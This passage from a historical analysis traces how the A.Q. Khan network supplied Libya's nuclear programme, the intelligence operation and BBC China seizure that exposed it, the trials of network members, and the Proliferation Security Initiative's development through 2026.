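In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein believe that most of this information came from China, which had passed it to Pakistan in the early 1980s. The papers included handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers made fun of the rival programme at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, so they had apparently worked for Khan.

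Libya said it had not acted on the documents or even checked whether they were credible. In 2004 the IAEA called this surprising, given how much effort Libya had put into enrichment. A government that wanted a bomb would logically have asked its engineers what they needed to build one.

Inspectors therefore searched universities, military workshops and missile plants for signs of weapons work. By 2008 they had found none and had concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture weapon components. This makes Libya's claim more plausible. Its leaders may also have seen little point in studying a bomb design years before they could expect to have material for it. But the IAEA could not rule out that Libya had received other documents, and it said that such a claim was practically impossible to prove or disprove.

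The IAEA learned that members of the network still had copies of sensitive material, including a substantial amount of information on making weapons, some of it more recent than a related document found in Iran. Much of the network's information was in electronic form, which made it easier to pass on. Another buyer might therefore have been able to use the documents that Libya could not.

### How close Libya came

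Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that Libya might have assembled the plant within four or five years, and then made highly enriched uranium in quantity, if it had kept going and nobody had exposed the network. Matuq and Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan leader, said that Libya had been five years from being able to make a weapon. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, calls their estimate "clearly unrealistic" in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Other officials told her that Libya had not had much of a programme.

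In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) attributes Libya's failure mainly to the weakness of its state. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the country's institutions in the 1970s, which left nobody able to plan and review a complicated technical project. She writes that scientists often did not come to work, and the government could not simply dismiss them because it had so few. Staff left some equipment in its packaging for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor because nobody could filter the cooling water.

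The case for the shorter estimate is that Libya was paying others to do the difficult work. The network planned to deliver a finished plant and offered continuing technical help with assembling and operating it. It had already found companies that could make most of the fixed parts, and much of the South African equipment was ready to ship. Libya's earlier failures with its own designs are therefore an imperfect guide to what it could have done with a purchased plant.

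Even so, Braut-Hegghammer's view fits the evidence better. The network had not found anyone who could make the P-2 rotors, and nobody had shown that Libyan staff could run even a small cascade of P-1s. Iran, which had more engineers and a more capable government, needed over ten years to test the P-1 successfully. The network could probably have delivered nearly all the fixed parts and perhaps, with a new supplier, some rotors. But Libya was very unlikely to have a plant producing enough uranium for ten weapons a year by 2008.

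## 2000–2012: Detection, seizure, confession and trials

American and British intelligence agencies had been following the Khan network for more than three years when Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003. They relied on intercepted messages and on informants among the suppliers. From 2002, IAEA inspectors separately traced the network by asking where Iran had obtained its centrifuges.

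### Inside the network

James Lawler, who led the CIA team that worked against Khan, has described the operation in recent interviews. Outsiders can check little of his account because most of the details are still secret. In Spyscape's podcast *Special Relationships, Part 3*, he dates the operation's start to late 1997 or early 1998. The CIA had known for years that Khan was buying equipment for Pakistan. But in an interview reported in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*, Lawler said "we did not imagine he was going to turn around" and supply other countries.

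Lawler's team set up companies abroad that appeared to sell goods for weapons programmes. Members of the network started to approach the companies within a few months. Lawler says the companies supplied equipment that the CIA had deliberately made faulty. He also says that no more than ten people at headquarters worked on the operation full time. Michael Smith, a writer on intelligence who appears in the same podcast, gives more credit to GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. Its intercepts showed who was working with Khan and who might be worth recruiting.

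The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the 2003 war, found that by early 2000 intelligence had revealed that Khan was discussing nuclear sales to several countries. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a report by an American commission on weapons intelligence, concluded that by 2000 intelligence agencies had information about centrifuge shipments meant for Libya.

The agencies were better at tracking Libya's purchases than at judging what it could do with them. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon in 2015 at the earliest. Two years later they moved the date to 2007, but inspections in Libya later showed that this was unrealistic. The commission found that analysts had often assumed that if a country bought equipment, it could use it.

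The IAEA began its own inquiry after Iran's Natanz site was exposed in August 2002. ElBaradei briefed the board in March 2003 and sent it three written reports by November, according to the IAEA (2004). The CIA meanwhile kept what it knew about Khan and Libya out of its public reports. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of the pressure on Libya, notes that the CIA's June 2003 report to Congress mentioned Libya's work with Russia but not Khan. The IAEA could compare the two customers, Iran and Libya, only after Libya had opened its stores. In 2004 it reported that both had obtained centrifuge designs from the same source, although the Arms Control Association noted that the IAEA did not name the network.

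### Watching while deliveries continued

Once the agencies had informants in the network, they could stop its shipments or let them pass to learn more. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later defended the decision to wait in his memoir, quoted in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017). He argued that officers who act on the first scrap of evidence remove only the visible part of a network, and the network grows back. By February 2004 he could say that the CIA and the British had identified the network's scientists, front companies, finances and factories on three continents.

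Tobey, who served on President Bush's National Security Council staff, adds that the CIA tried to watch Khan so closely that he could do little harm. But the deliveries continued, and Libya received the weapon documents and crates of P-2 parts after the agencies had learned that it was a customer. Tenet acknowledged that the CIA had confirmed deliveries of centrifuges to Khan's customers. Simon & Schuster calls the delay a "profound failure" in its advertising for *Fallout*, a book it published about the CIA's operation. An advertisement is weak evidence, but the dates of the deliveries give the charge some support.

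An arrest in 2000 would have done little to hinder Iran, which already had its centrifuge drawings, but it might have stopped the last deliveries to North Korea. The centrifuge parts that reached Libya after 2000 did no lasting harm, because Libya never assembled them and the United States later removed them. The weapon documents were more serious, since anyone who handled them on the way to Libya could have kept a copy. The American commission reported that the agencies had traced Libya's weapon design to the network, but the public version of its report does not reveal whether the agencies knew in time to intervene.

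Waiting produced the evidence that eventually persuaded Pakistan to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) argued that American sanctions on Pakistan in 1990 had deprived Washington of contacts who might have helped uncover Khan and of influence over the government that could stop him. A vague accusation in 2000 would probably have met the same denials as the IAEA's questions in the 1990s. By February 2002, however, American intelligence had recorded Khan and Matuq, the head of Libya's programme, in Casablanca discussing centrifuge imports, which weakened the case for waiting longer.

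Accounts differ on when the CIA recruited the Tinners, the Swiss family whose son Urs had supervised production at the Malaysian factory SCOPE. His father, Friedrich, told a Swiss court in 2012 that he had made the first contact himself and that the family had signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003. Urs did not contradict him in court, but generally avoided the subject. According to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, the press had earlier reported that Urs began working for the agency in about 2000 or 2001. If so, the CIA had a source at SCOPE while the factory made and shipped all four of its consignments. If Friedrich's date is right, the CIA recruited the family too late to learn of the earlier consignments from them in advance.

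### The seizure of the cargo

In the summer of 2003 the CIA was following a shipment from SCOPE. Workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts in August, and satellites tracked them to Dubai, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. There the network relabelled them as used machinery and transferred them to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya.

Accounts differ on who told the agencies about the ship. Smith credits an agent inside the network who worked for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Urs Tinner told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about a delivery for Libya, but Eurasia Review's *Family Charged With Aiding Nuclear Smuggling* reports that Swiss prosecutors could not confirm this. Both men may have passed on information.

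The Americans expected the seizure to alert Khan, so they approached Pakistan first. Bush met Musharraf in New York on 24 September 2003 and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet brought blueprints and drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. He presented the matter as treason, telling Musharraf that Khan had stolen Pakistan's secrets and sold them. Khan was a national hero, and Tobey thought this charge would be more persuasive in Pakistan than a complaint about proliferation.

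Lawler's account of Musharraf's reply differs from Tobey's. Lawler attributes to him the outburst quoted in the headline of Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). In Tobey's version, Musharraf answered curtly, "Thank you George, I will take care of this." Tobey's version is probably closer to what Musharraf told Tenet, because it is more detailed and draws on Tenet's own memoir, although Musharraf may have spoken more freely elsewhere.

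The United States and Britain told the German government about the cargo, and officials contacted the shipping company. DW reported that an American warship then escorted the BBC China to port. On about 3 October, the authorities removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of parts from the ship at Taranto, in southern Italy. The ship then continued to Libya. Officials later disagreed about how much the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new American-led programme for stopping such cargoes, had contributed.

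The searchers missed a sixth container, which held P-2 parts and reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the country renounced nuclear weapons. The IAEA mentioned it in a footnote to its May 2004 report, and an IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that it had been on the BBC China. Libya reported the container to inspectors, who saw no sign of an attempt to hide it, and the parts later left the country.

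Most accounts trace these parts to Turkey. According to Business Recorder, an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation told Reuters that workshops there had assembled them and that they had travelled through Dubai. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) gives Malaysia as the source instead. Turkey seems more likely, because diplomats also told Agence France-Presse that it was a source of Libya's parts. If so, the agencies intercepted the goods from a factory where they had an informant but missed goods on the same ship that came from another workshop. This casts some doubt on whether years of watching had given them a full picture of the network. Dawn's *West missed N shipment for Libya from Turkey* quotes the former weapons inspector David Albright, who told Reuters that the container was an example of the "failure of export controls".

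U.S. officials revealed little about the seizure even after it became public. Those quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* insisted that the shipment had not come from Pakistan. This was true of the parts but misleading about their design. The same article reports that Libya's continuing interest in nuclear arms had surprised Washington, although the agencies had known of the shipments since 2000. One likely reason is that very few officials knew. Tenet did not even tell Secretary of State Colin Powell about the secret talks with Libya until September 2003.

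### Why Libya gave up its programme

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. American and Libyan officials and outside scholars have given different reasons for the decision, including sanctions, the Iraq war, the seizure and the talks.

Libya wanted a deal because of sanctions. The United States had imposed broad sanctions in 1986, and the United Nations added its own in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. The United Nations suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing, but American officials told Libya that theirs would remain until it gave up its weapons programmes. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) concluded that decades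 of sanctions had finally had an effect.

Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges after secret talks with the United States and Britain had begun in May 1999. Economic pressure had persuaded Gaddafi to negotiate but not to stop buying. *They Will Laugh at Us* attributes this to distrust. Washington had shown no interest when Libya tried to offer up its programme before the 1992 sanctions, and Libya's leaders suspected that the real American aim was to overthrow them. They saw a bomb as insurance in case the talks failed.

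In March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi and Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, made the approach that led to the agreement, telling MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about weapons. According to The Washington Times (2004), Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said that Gaddafi decided to "come clean" once Bush had shown how dangerous it was to mix terrorism with such weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney pointed out during the 2004 election campaign that Libya's announcement came only five days after American troops had captured Saddam Hussein.

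Cheney's argument from Saddam's capture is weak, because Libya had made its main admissions to American and British experts by 12 December, shortly before the capture. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that the pictures of Saddam made Gaddafi hesitate, because he feared that a public admission would give the United States a reason to attack him too. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had to telephone him and promise a positive response. The invasion of Iraq probably did matter, since it made American threats more believable. But Miller reports in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove* that the British had already raised Libya's weapons with Gaddafi in 2002.

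Libya kept denying its nuclear programme for months after the invasion of Iraq. In Tripoli in September 2003, Gaddafi told Stephen Kappes, the CIA's negotiator, that he wanted to "clean the file", then angrily denied having any such weapons. He objected to inspections but conceded that technical experts might make "visits".

On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the seized cargo. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began, and they agreed to a first visit by experts later that month. During that visit the Libyans were fairly open about missiles and chemical weapons but said their nuclear work was for electricity. On 20 November Kappes gave them the recording of Khan and Matuq. During the experts' second visit, in December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and showed them the uranium hexafluoride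 and the bomb documents.

Lawler remembers a single dramatic moment when the Libyans saw the evidence from the ship and said, "By Allah, you're right." Tobey's article and *They Will Laugh at Us* describe a slower sequence, which is more useful for judging the seizure. The seizure ended Libya's refusal to let experts in, but Libya admitted its nuclear aims only after seeing more evidence.

The two governments' discretion about the seizure also helped. John Bolton, a State Department official known for his hard line on Libya, planned a press conference about it, but Tenet stopped him. Saif later said that this discretion had convinced his father that Washington and London were not looking for an excuse to attack. Saif was by then promoting better relations with the West, so he may have exaggerated the trust between them. But *They Will Laugh at Us* shows that at each stage Libya admitted roughly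 what the other side already knew, and a country that fears punishment for confessing has less to lose by it when its accusers already have proof.

The American commission called the seizure a "critical factor" and suggested that Libya's slow technical progress may also have contributed. The Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004) reported that White House officials said at the time only that the seizure may have been one factor, and noted that the talks had started six months earlier. The evidence suggests that sanctions and fear of attack brought Libya into the talks, while the seizure and the recording ended its hope of keeping the centrifuges. Without the intelligence, Libya might well have surrendered its chemical weapons and missiles and continued to deny the rest.

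American and British teams removed Libya's uranium hexafluoride, its centrifuges and most of the related equipment between January and March 2004. Libya's chemical disarmament was less complete. After Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent.

### Khan's confession and pardon

Libya's disclosures made it much harder for Musharraf to avoid acting against Khan. Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, had brought Musharraf further evidence on 6 October 2003, but Khan remained free for months. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest in Islamabad. In February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared him a free citizen, although the authorities continued to restrict his movements.

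Pakistan refused to let the IAEA question Khan in person, so inspectors had to send their questions through the government. Pakistan did supply old centrifuge parts for the IAEA's comparison of uranium particles, and it gave information that helped inspectors work out where most of Libya's weapon documents had probably come from. But inspectors could not confront Khan with his partners' statements, and the officials who relayed his answers worked for a government that some of those answers might embarrass.

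In the spring of 2006, Pakistan released the last of Khan's Pakistani associates still in detention, Muhammad Farooq, apparently to house arrest. Farooq was a former centrifuge director at Khan's laboratory, not the Dubai businessman Mohamed Farouq. *End of AQ network*, which Muhammad Tahir posted in 2009, reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said on 2 May that "this chapter is closed". The United States had limited means to object. It was giving Pakistan aid mainly to secure help against al-Qaeda, and the Carnegie Endowment questioned whether cutting that aid would change Musharraf's mind.

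### The trials

Other countries prosecuted members of the network, but most of those convicted spent little time in prison. The table compares the main cases. Its figures come from Albright and Rietz, except for the length of the Tinners' sentences, which comes from Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

| Person and country | Accusation | Outcome | Time held | What weakened the case |
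|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner, Switzerland | Knowingly helping Libya's weapons programme, under the War Materiel Act | Guilty pleas in 2012: 50 months for Urs, 41 for Marco, two years suspended for Friedrich | Urs and Marco had served their terms before the trial; Friedrich had served five months | The government destroyed files, and the United States gave no legal assistance |
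| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Supplying equipment for Libya's enrichment plant | Five and a half years in prison | Two years | Lerch was in Switzerland, and extradition took about a year |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, South Africa | Making and trying to export enrichment equipment without permits | Plea agreement in 2007, with prison terms of up to 18 years that the court largely replaced | Five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest | A negotiated plea replaced a full trial |
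| Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, Malaysia | No criminal charge | No trial | Four years under a security law | Malaysian officials had found no export law that he had broken |

South African prosecutors had the best physical evidence. After the BBC China seizure, someone in South Africa allegedly received a text message that began "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", according to the Mail & Guardian. But the equipment had not been destroyed when police raided Tradefin's workshop. Evidence from Tahir, who was never tried himself, also helped to convict others. The plea agreement included a statement he had given in Kuala Lumpur in 2006, as the notes to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chapter 6* (2010) show.

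In Switzerland, the government was the main obstacle to the case against the Tinner family. Investigators opened the case in early 2004, and American officials privately vouched for the family. In 2007 the Swiss cabinet blocked an investigation into the Tinners' work for the CIA and secretly ordered most of the evidence destroyed. Officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. According to the Arms Control Association, the cabinet said it did this to keep nuclear weapon designs from spreading. A 2009 Swiss parliamentary report described American pressure to destroy the material.

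The designs posed a real risk, but the cabinet could have dealt with it in a way that did less damage to the prosecution. At the end of 2008 prosecutors found copies of some of the documents in their archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. This time the cabinet consulted the IAEA, replaced the sensitive passages with filler text and let prosecutors use the rest. These copies and the evidence that Switzerland had already shared with other governments were enough to rebuild the case. If the cabinet had done the same in 2007, prosecutors would have kept far more evidence, including records of the Tinners' income.

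The judges accepted the plea agreement reluctantly, because they feared that a full trial would collapse without the destroyed evidence. They thought the sentences too short, especially for Friedrich, whom they considered the ringleader. They also refused to treat the Tinners' work for the CIA as an important reason for leniency. They believed the family had cooperated mainly for money and to avoid punishment, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay them. The judges presented evidence that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, and suspected that some of the money was still hidden.

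Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial and whose institute had helped the Swiss prosecutors, wrote that the conviction would deter others. Their own figures make this doubtful, because most of the more than 50 key people they counted in the network never faced a court. Those who escaped prosecution included Peter Griffin, Mohamed Farouq, SCOPE's directors and several Libyan officials. In a separate case, a Swiss court acquitted an engineer accused of helping the Tinners and awarded him 35,000 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner assistant acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*. A supplier looking at these results would have seen that prison was possible but unlikely, and that a family could earn millions before anyone arrested them.

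### Designs on computer disks

The trials dealt with people and equipment, but the network had also put its designs on computers. Libya gave the IAEA two compact disks. One held a full set of P-1 drawings with instructions for assembly and testing, and the other held similar material on the P-2. Khan had spent years collecting his first designs in the Netherlands, but by the time of the Libyan order his partners could hand over a comparable collection on a disk.

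In 2008 the IAEA called the network's electronic files on nuclear weapon design "more disturbing" than those on centrifuges. Some members of the network had documents on shaping highly enriched uranium and testing weapon components. The IAEA promised to continue investigating but did not claim to have found every copy.

It had no means of doing so. Missing uranium can show up in a state's accounts, but copying a file leaves the original in place and may not appear in any customs or shipping record. Destroying the Swiss files removed only the copies the authorities had found. In 2012 Albright and Rietz still suspected that the Tinners had centrifuge and weapon designs, and urged the American and Swiss governments to keep watching the family.

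## 2003–2026: The Proliferation Security Initiative

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a voluntary arrangement in which governments help each other stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods. President Bush announced it on 31 May 2003, about four months before the seizure of centrifuge parts on the BBC China. The Initiative deals with goods that are already on their way, whereas export controls work only if an official refuses a licence before the goods leave.

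### The So San

On 9 December 2002, Spanish naval vessels stopped a freighter called the So San in the Arabian Sea. The United States had tracked the ship since shortly after it left North Korea and had asked Spain to act. Kerr, in *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, reports that the ship flew no flag and its name was obscured. According to Ahlström (2005), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, the boarding party looked under sacks of cement and found 15 Scud missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, an ingredient of rocket fuel. The ship's manifest listed neither.

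Washington had apparently feared that the missiles were going to Iraq. But on 11 December Yemen protested that it had bought them, and after telephone calls between the two governments the United States let the ship go. The missiles reached Yemen three days later. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said there was authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment". A warship may board a vessel with no nationality, but no international law prohibited North Korea from selling missiles or Yemen from buying them.

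The law probably does not fully explain the release. According to Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair*, several experts told the Washington Post that the ship was breaking various laws, and that the authorities would almost certainly have confiscated the cargo on a technicality if the buyer had been Iran. Fleischer said that Yemen, an ally against terrorism, was no threat to the United States. The release was still embarrassing, because in a strategy published the day before, the White House had called interdiction a critical part of its policy on weapons of mass destruction.

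### What the participants promised

In his speech announcing the Initiative, Bush said that the United States and its allies were working on new agreements to search planes and ships and "seize illegal weapons or missile technologies". Eleven governments held their first meeting in Madrid in June 2003: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Poland, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. By their second meeting, in July, they were stressing that they would act within existing law.

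In September 2003, the participating states agreed in Paris on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles*. Participants promise to stop suspect shipments, exchange information quickly while protecting each other's secrets, and strengthen their own laws where necessary. They also promise not to carry such cargoes themselves, and to search ships under their own flag when another state shows good cause. They agree to search suspect ships in their ports and coastal waters, make suspect aircraft land or refuse them passage, and inspect cargo at transshipment points. If another country wants to board one of their ships, they will "seriously consider" agreeing.

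Two of these commitments fit the Khan network better than the rules of the 1970s did. The Statement covers "non-state actors" as well as governments, so it applies to private middlemen like Tahir. The promise on transshipment points applies to ports like Dubai, where the network relabelled its crates. But participants commit to act only as far as their national laws permit and in line with international law. The Initiative gave governments no new legal powers and no legal duty to act.

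### Where a government may search a ship

A government has the most authority over a foreign ship when the ship is in one of its ports, where it can enforce its customs laws. In 1999 Indian officials searched a North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, at an Indian port and confiscated missile equipment apparently meant for Pakistan. They justified the seizure on the ground that the crew had not declared the equipment. According to Ahlström, the officials later made clear that they would not have seized properly declared goods in transit.

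Within 12 nautical miles of the coast, foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage", and carrying dangerous cargo does not in itself end that right. From there to 24 miles, a coastal state can enforce its customs rules, but only against violations that affect its own territory. Further out, normally only the country where a ship is registered, known as the flag state, may stop it. The exceptions include piracy, the slave trade and ships without nationality, but not trade in weapons of mass destruction.

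The promise to search ships in coastal waters is therefore hard to reconcile with the right of innocent passage. In 1989 the United States had agreed with the Soviet Union that ships have this right whatever their cargo. China questioned the Initiative's legality, and in 2006 Indonesia refused an American request to join because it thought the Initiative violated the law of the sea. The Statement's references to international law formally answer this objection, but because of them participants cannot use the Statement to justify a search.

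Officials look for any existing law that a suspect shipment may have broken. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) calls this the "broken tail-light scenario", after the minor fault that gives police a reason to stop a car. Bringing the ship into a cooperative port is usually easiest, as Germany did by asking the BBC China's owner to divert it to Italy. Customs officers there then have a reason to hold any undeclared cargo.

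Boarding a ship on the open sea requires the flag state's consent, which may take time to obtain. More than 70 percent of commercial ships sail under the flag of a country other than their owner's, often one with loose regulation. The United States therefore signed boarding agreements with 11 countries between 2004 and 2010, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest ship registries. According to NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, the agreements let one government ask the other to confirm a suspect ship's registration, then search the ship and detain it if necessary. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse. The BBC China sailed under the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, which did not sign such an agreement until 2010.

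These agreements would not have changed the outcome of the So San case, because the Spanish navy could already board the ship but the difficulty was keeping the cargo. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements do not necessarily allow seizure, and it doubts that the case would clearly have ended differently under the Initiative.

Government ships and aircraft are exempt from interdiction. In the summer of 2002 a Pakistani military transport plane reportedly collected missile goods in North Korea, and the Congressional Research Service states that participants could not legally have intercepted it.

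### Who deserved credit for the BBC China

American officials soon presented the BBC China seizure as the Initiative's first great success. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said that the Initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the centrifuge parts. That September John Bolton, one of the Initiative's chief architects, said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to disarm.

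In 2005 Boese challenged these claims in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, an article in the magazine Arms Control Today. The article quoted John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, who said the operation was "separate" from the Initiative and came from earlier work against the Khan network. A foreign official who knew the operation agreed, saying it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". Wolf had no obvious wish to belittle the Initiative, which he thought could be very important "if made to work".

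The administration then retreated. On 31 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, said only that the Initiative had provided a "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had contributed and that the Initiative had been at an early stage. Another official, Stephen Rademaker, argued that when several participants cooperate, no one can say whether an operation belongs to the Initiative. He thought the question did not matter, because interdictions were taking place and smuggling had become harder.

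The timing supports Wolf, since the CIA had been working against the network for years and workers in Malaysia loaded the parts in August 2003, before participants at the Paris meeting agreed on the Statement. Kerr (2006), citing the journalist Ron Suskind, likewise attributed the tip to a CIA source inside the network. Diverting the ship required only a request to its owner, and Germany had stopped suspect shipments before the Initiative existed.

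Germany and Italy were both founding members, and the meetings that summer may have sped up cooperation, but no published evidence shows that they did. The seizure is therefore weak evidence that the Initiative worked, although it was an intelligence operation that used the kind of cooperation the Initiative was set up to encourage.

The dispute mattered because officials had so few other cases they could discuss. Kerr complained that the administration had promoted the Initiative as a substitute for arms control without giving specific evidence that it worked. Cirincione and Williams (2005) were less critical in *Putting PSI into Perspective*, calling it "a good program" that had been "puffed up out of proportion". They considered it useful for enforcing export controls but unable to stop the spread of weapons by itself.

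### Secret successes

Participants do not normally publicise their interdictions, because details could expose informants and methods. The public has had to rely on totals from American officials. Rice claimed 11 successful operations over nine months in 2004 and 2005. Robert Joseph, who succeeded Bolton, counted about two dozen between April 2005 and April 2006. In July 2006 he said the Initiative had helped stop more than 30 shipments, including exports for Iran's missile programme and equipment related to heavy water for its nuclear programme.

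These figures do not show how many shipments would have got through without the Initiative. The United States was already cooperating with other countries on interdictions before 2003. The Congressional Research Service adds that a rise in seizures could result from better intelligence or from more smuggling. A fall could mean that smugglers had given up or found another route.

Most people who know the secret cases have been involved in the programme. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute Press, 2009), for example, is an assessment by former American officials who helped create the initiative, based on their own experience and interviews with colleagues. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, recommended in 2006 that the government adopt ways to measure results, and concluded in 2012 that the government still needed better ones.

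Participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative had held 13 exercises by the end of 2004 and more than 38 by January 2010, according to an American ambassador. One in Singapore in October 2009 involved about 2,000 people, 18 ships and eight aircraft. The exercises give customs officers, lawyers and naval crews practice in working together, which may well save time in a real case. But the organisers know in advance which ship is carrying the suspect cargo, which is usually the hardest thing to find out in a real interdiction.

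### Members and activity in 2025 and 2026

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 116 states, up from 105 in 2018. Nine governments joined between January and October 2024, according to the U.S. government's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative*. A government joins just by publicly endorsing the Statement, so the total is a poor measure of how much each member does. Even so, of the 13 countries that the IAEA linked to the supply of Libya's order, only Pakistan and South Africa are not on the list. The United Arab Emirates and Turkey are on it, as is Malaysia, which endorsed the Statement in 2014. Libya is also on the list.

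China, India and Indonesia remain outside the initiative. Russia joined in May 2004 after initially doubting the legality of stopping cargo in transit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative*. In October 2022 Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to an experts' meeting in Rome. TASS's *Moscow protests Italy’s move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting* quotes the Russian foreign ministry as insisting that Russia was still a full member. Russia is missing from the current list of participants and from the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Operational Experts Group* page, which names the 20 states that plan most of the work. The group had 21 members in 2018, including Russia.

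The exercises continue. In April 2025 representatives of 14 states met at the French naval base in Toulon, where France demonstrated how to board a suspect ship, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *2025 PSI Golden Isles exercise held in France* (2025). That December experts from 26 countries joined a larger exercise in Tokyo, with ships from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *APER Joint Statement* (2025) records New Zealand's offer to host the next Asia-Pacific exercise in 2026.

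American forces have meanwhile made some seizures in the open. In November 2025, special forces boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, took dual-use components that had come from China and were bound for Iran, and let the ship continue (Eisenman 2025, *China Policy Monitor No. 1658*). In April 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026), American forces fired on and seized the Iranian container ship Touska, which was trying to evade a blockade of Iran's ports and was probably carrying dual-use goods. China objected to interference with "normal international trade relations".

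The Touska seizure relied on force and a blockade, whereas the Initiative's boarding agreements rely on consent. The seizure shows that the United States can stop a ship without the flag state's agreement if it accepts the diplomatic and military risks, which few other governments could do.

### Speed, and what ships do not carry

The Initiative's main strength is that governments could set it up quickly. They agreed on the Statement about three months after Bush's speech, and no parliament had to ratify it. A treaty took longer. Governments adopted a protocol on transporting such weapons by sea in 2005, and the US Senate approved it in 2008, but in 2012 Congress was still considering the laws needed to put it into effect. The protocol also relies on the flag state's consent, so it did not remove the main legal obstacle.

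The Initiative depends on intelligence even more than on law. Participants promise to search ships they "reasonably" suspect, so they first need information that justifies suspicion. Even nuclear experts in Malaysia had failed to recognise the parts carried by the BBC China, so a customs officer in Dubai would have had little chance without a tip. A larger membership gives governments more places to act on tips without producing the tips themselves.

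The Initiative could have disrupted the Libyan order more than any of Khan's other known deals, because the order involved many commercial shipments over several years through countries that now participate. It would have been less useful against a delivery to North Korea on a government aircraft. Pakistan's absence is also a limitation, since the first chance to search Khan's own exports was at Pakistani airports and harbours.

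Bush tried to widen the Initiative on 11 February 2004, a week after Khan's televised confession. He proposed that participants also close smugglers' laboratories, freeze their assets and bring them to justice. The participants supported the idea in Lisbon that March, but Ahlström found that it had led to no concrete measures by the end of the year. At later meetings, participants discussed the financing of weapons programmes, and by 2023 they were also discussing cryptocurrency.

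Searching ships offers little protection against the spread of designs. A boarding party might find a compact disk like those Libya received if it knew to look for one, but it cannot intercept a file sent electronically. The Initiative's experts discussed technology transfer at a 2015 meeting in Ottawa, and the 2025 exercise in Tokyo included discussion of "intangible" transfers. The specific searches and seizures in the 2003 Statement still apply only to physical cargo.

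## 2004–2026: Security Council Resolution 1540

Governments that joined the Proliferation Security Initiative promised to strengthen their export laws, but the promise was not binding. On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which is binding and requires every UN member to outlaw private dealing in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control trade in the goods used to make them.

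President Bush had asked for such a resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003, the day before he met Musharraf about Khan. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an American draft circulated among the Council's five permanent members from December, and they discussed it for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) says that the proposal began mainly as a counter-proliferation initiative and became a more focused code of conduct that all five could accept.

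Khan's televised confession came during these talks. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* lists it among the reasons for the resolution, along with the fear of terrorists after September 2001. The resolution does not mention Khan or Pakistan. Pakistan held an elected seat on the Council in 2004 and voted in favour.

### What the resolution requires

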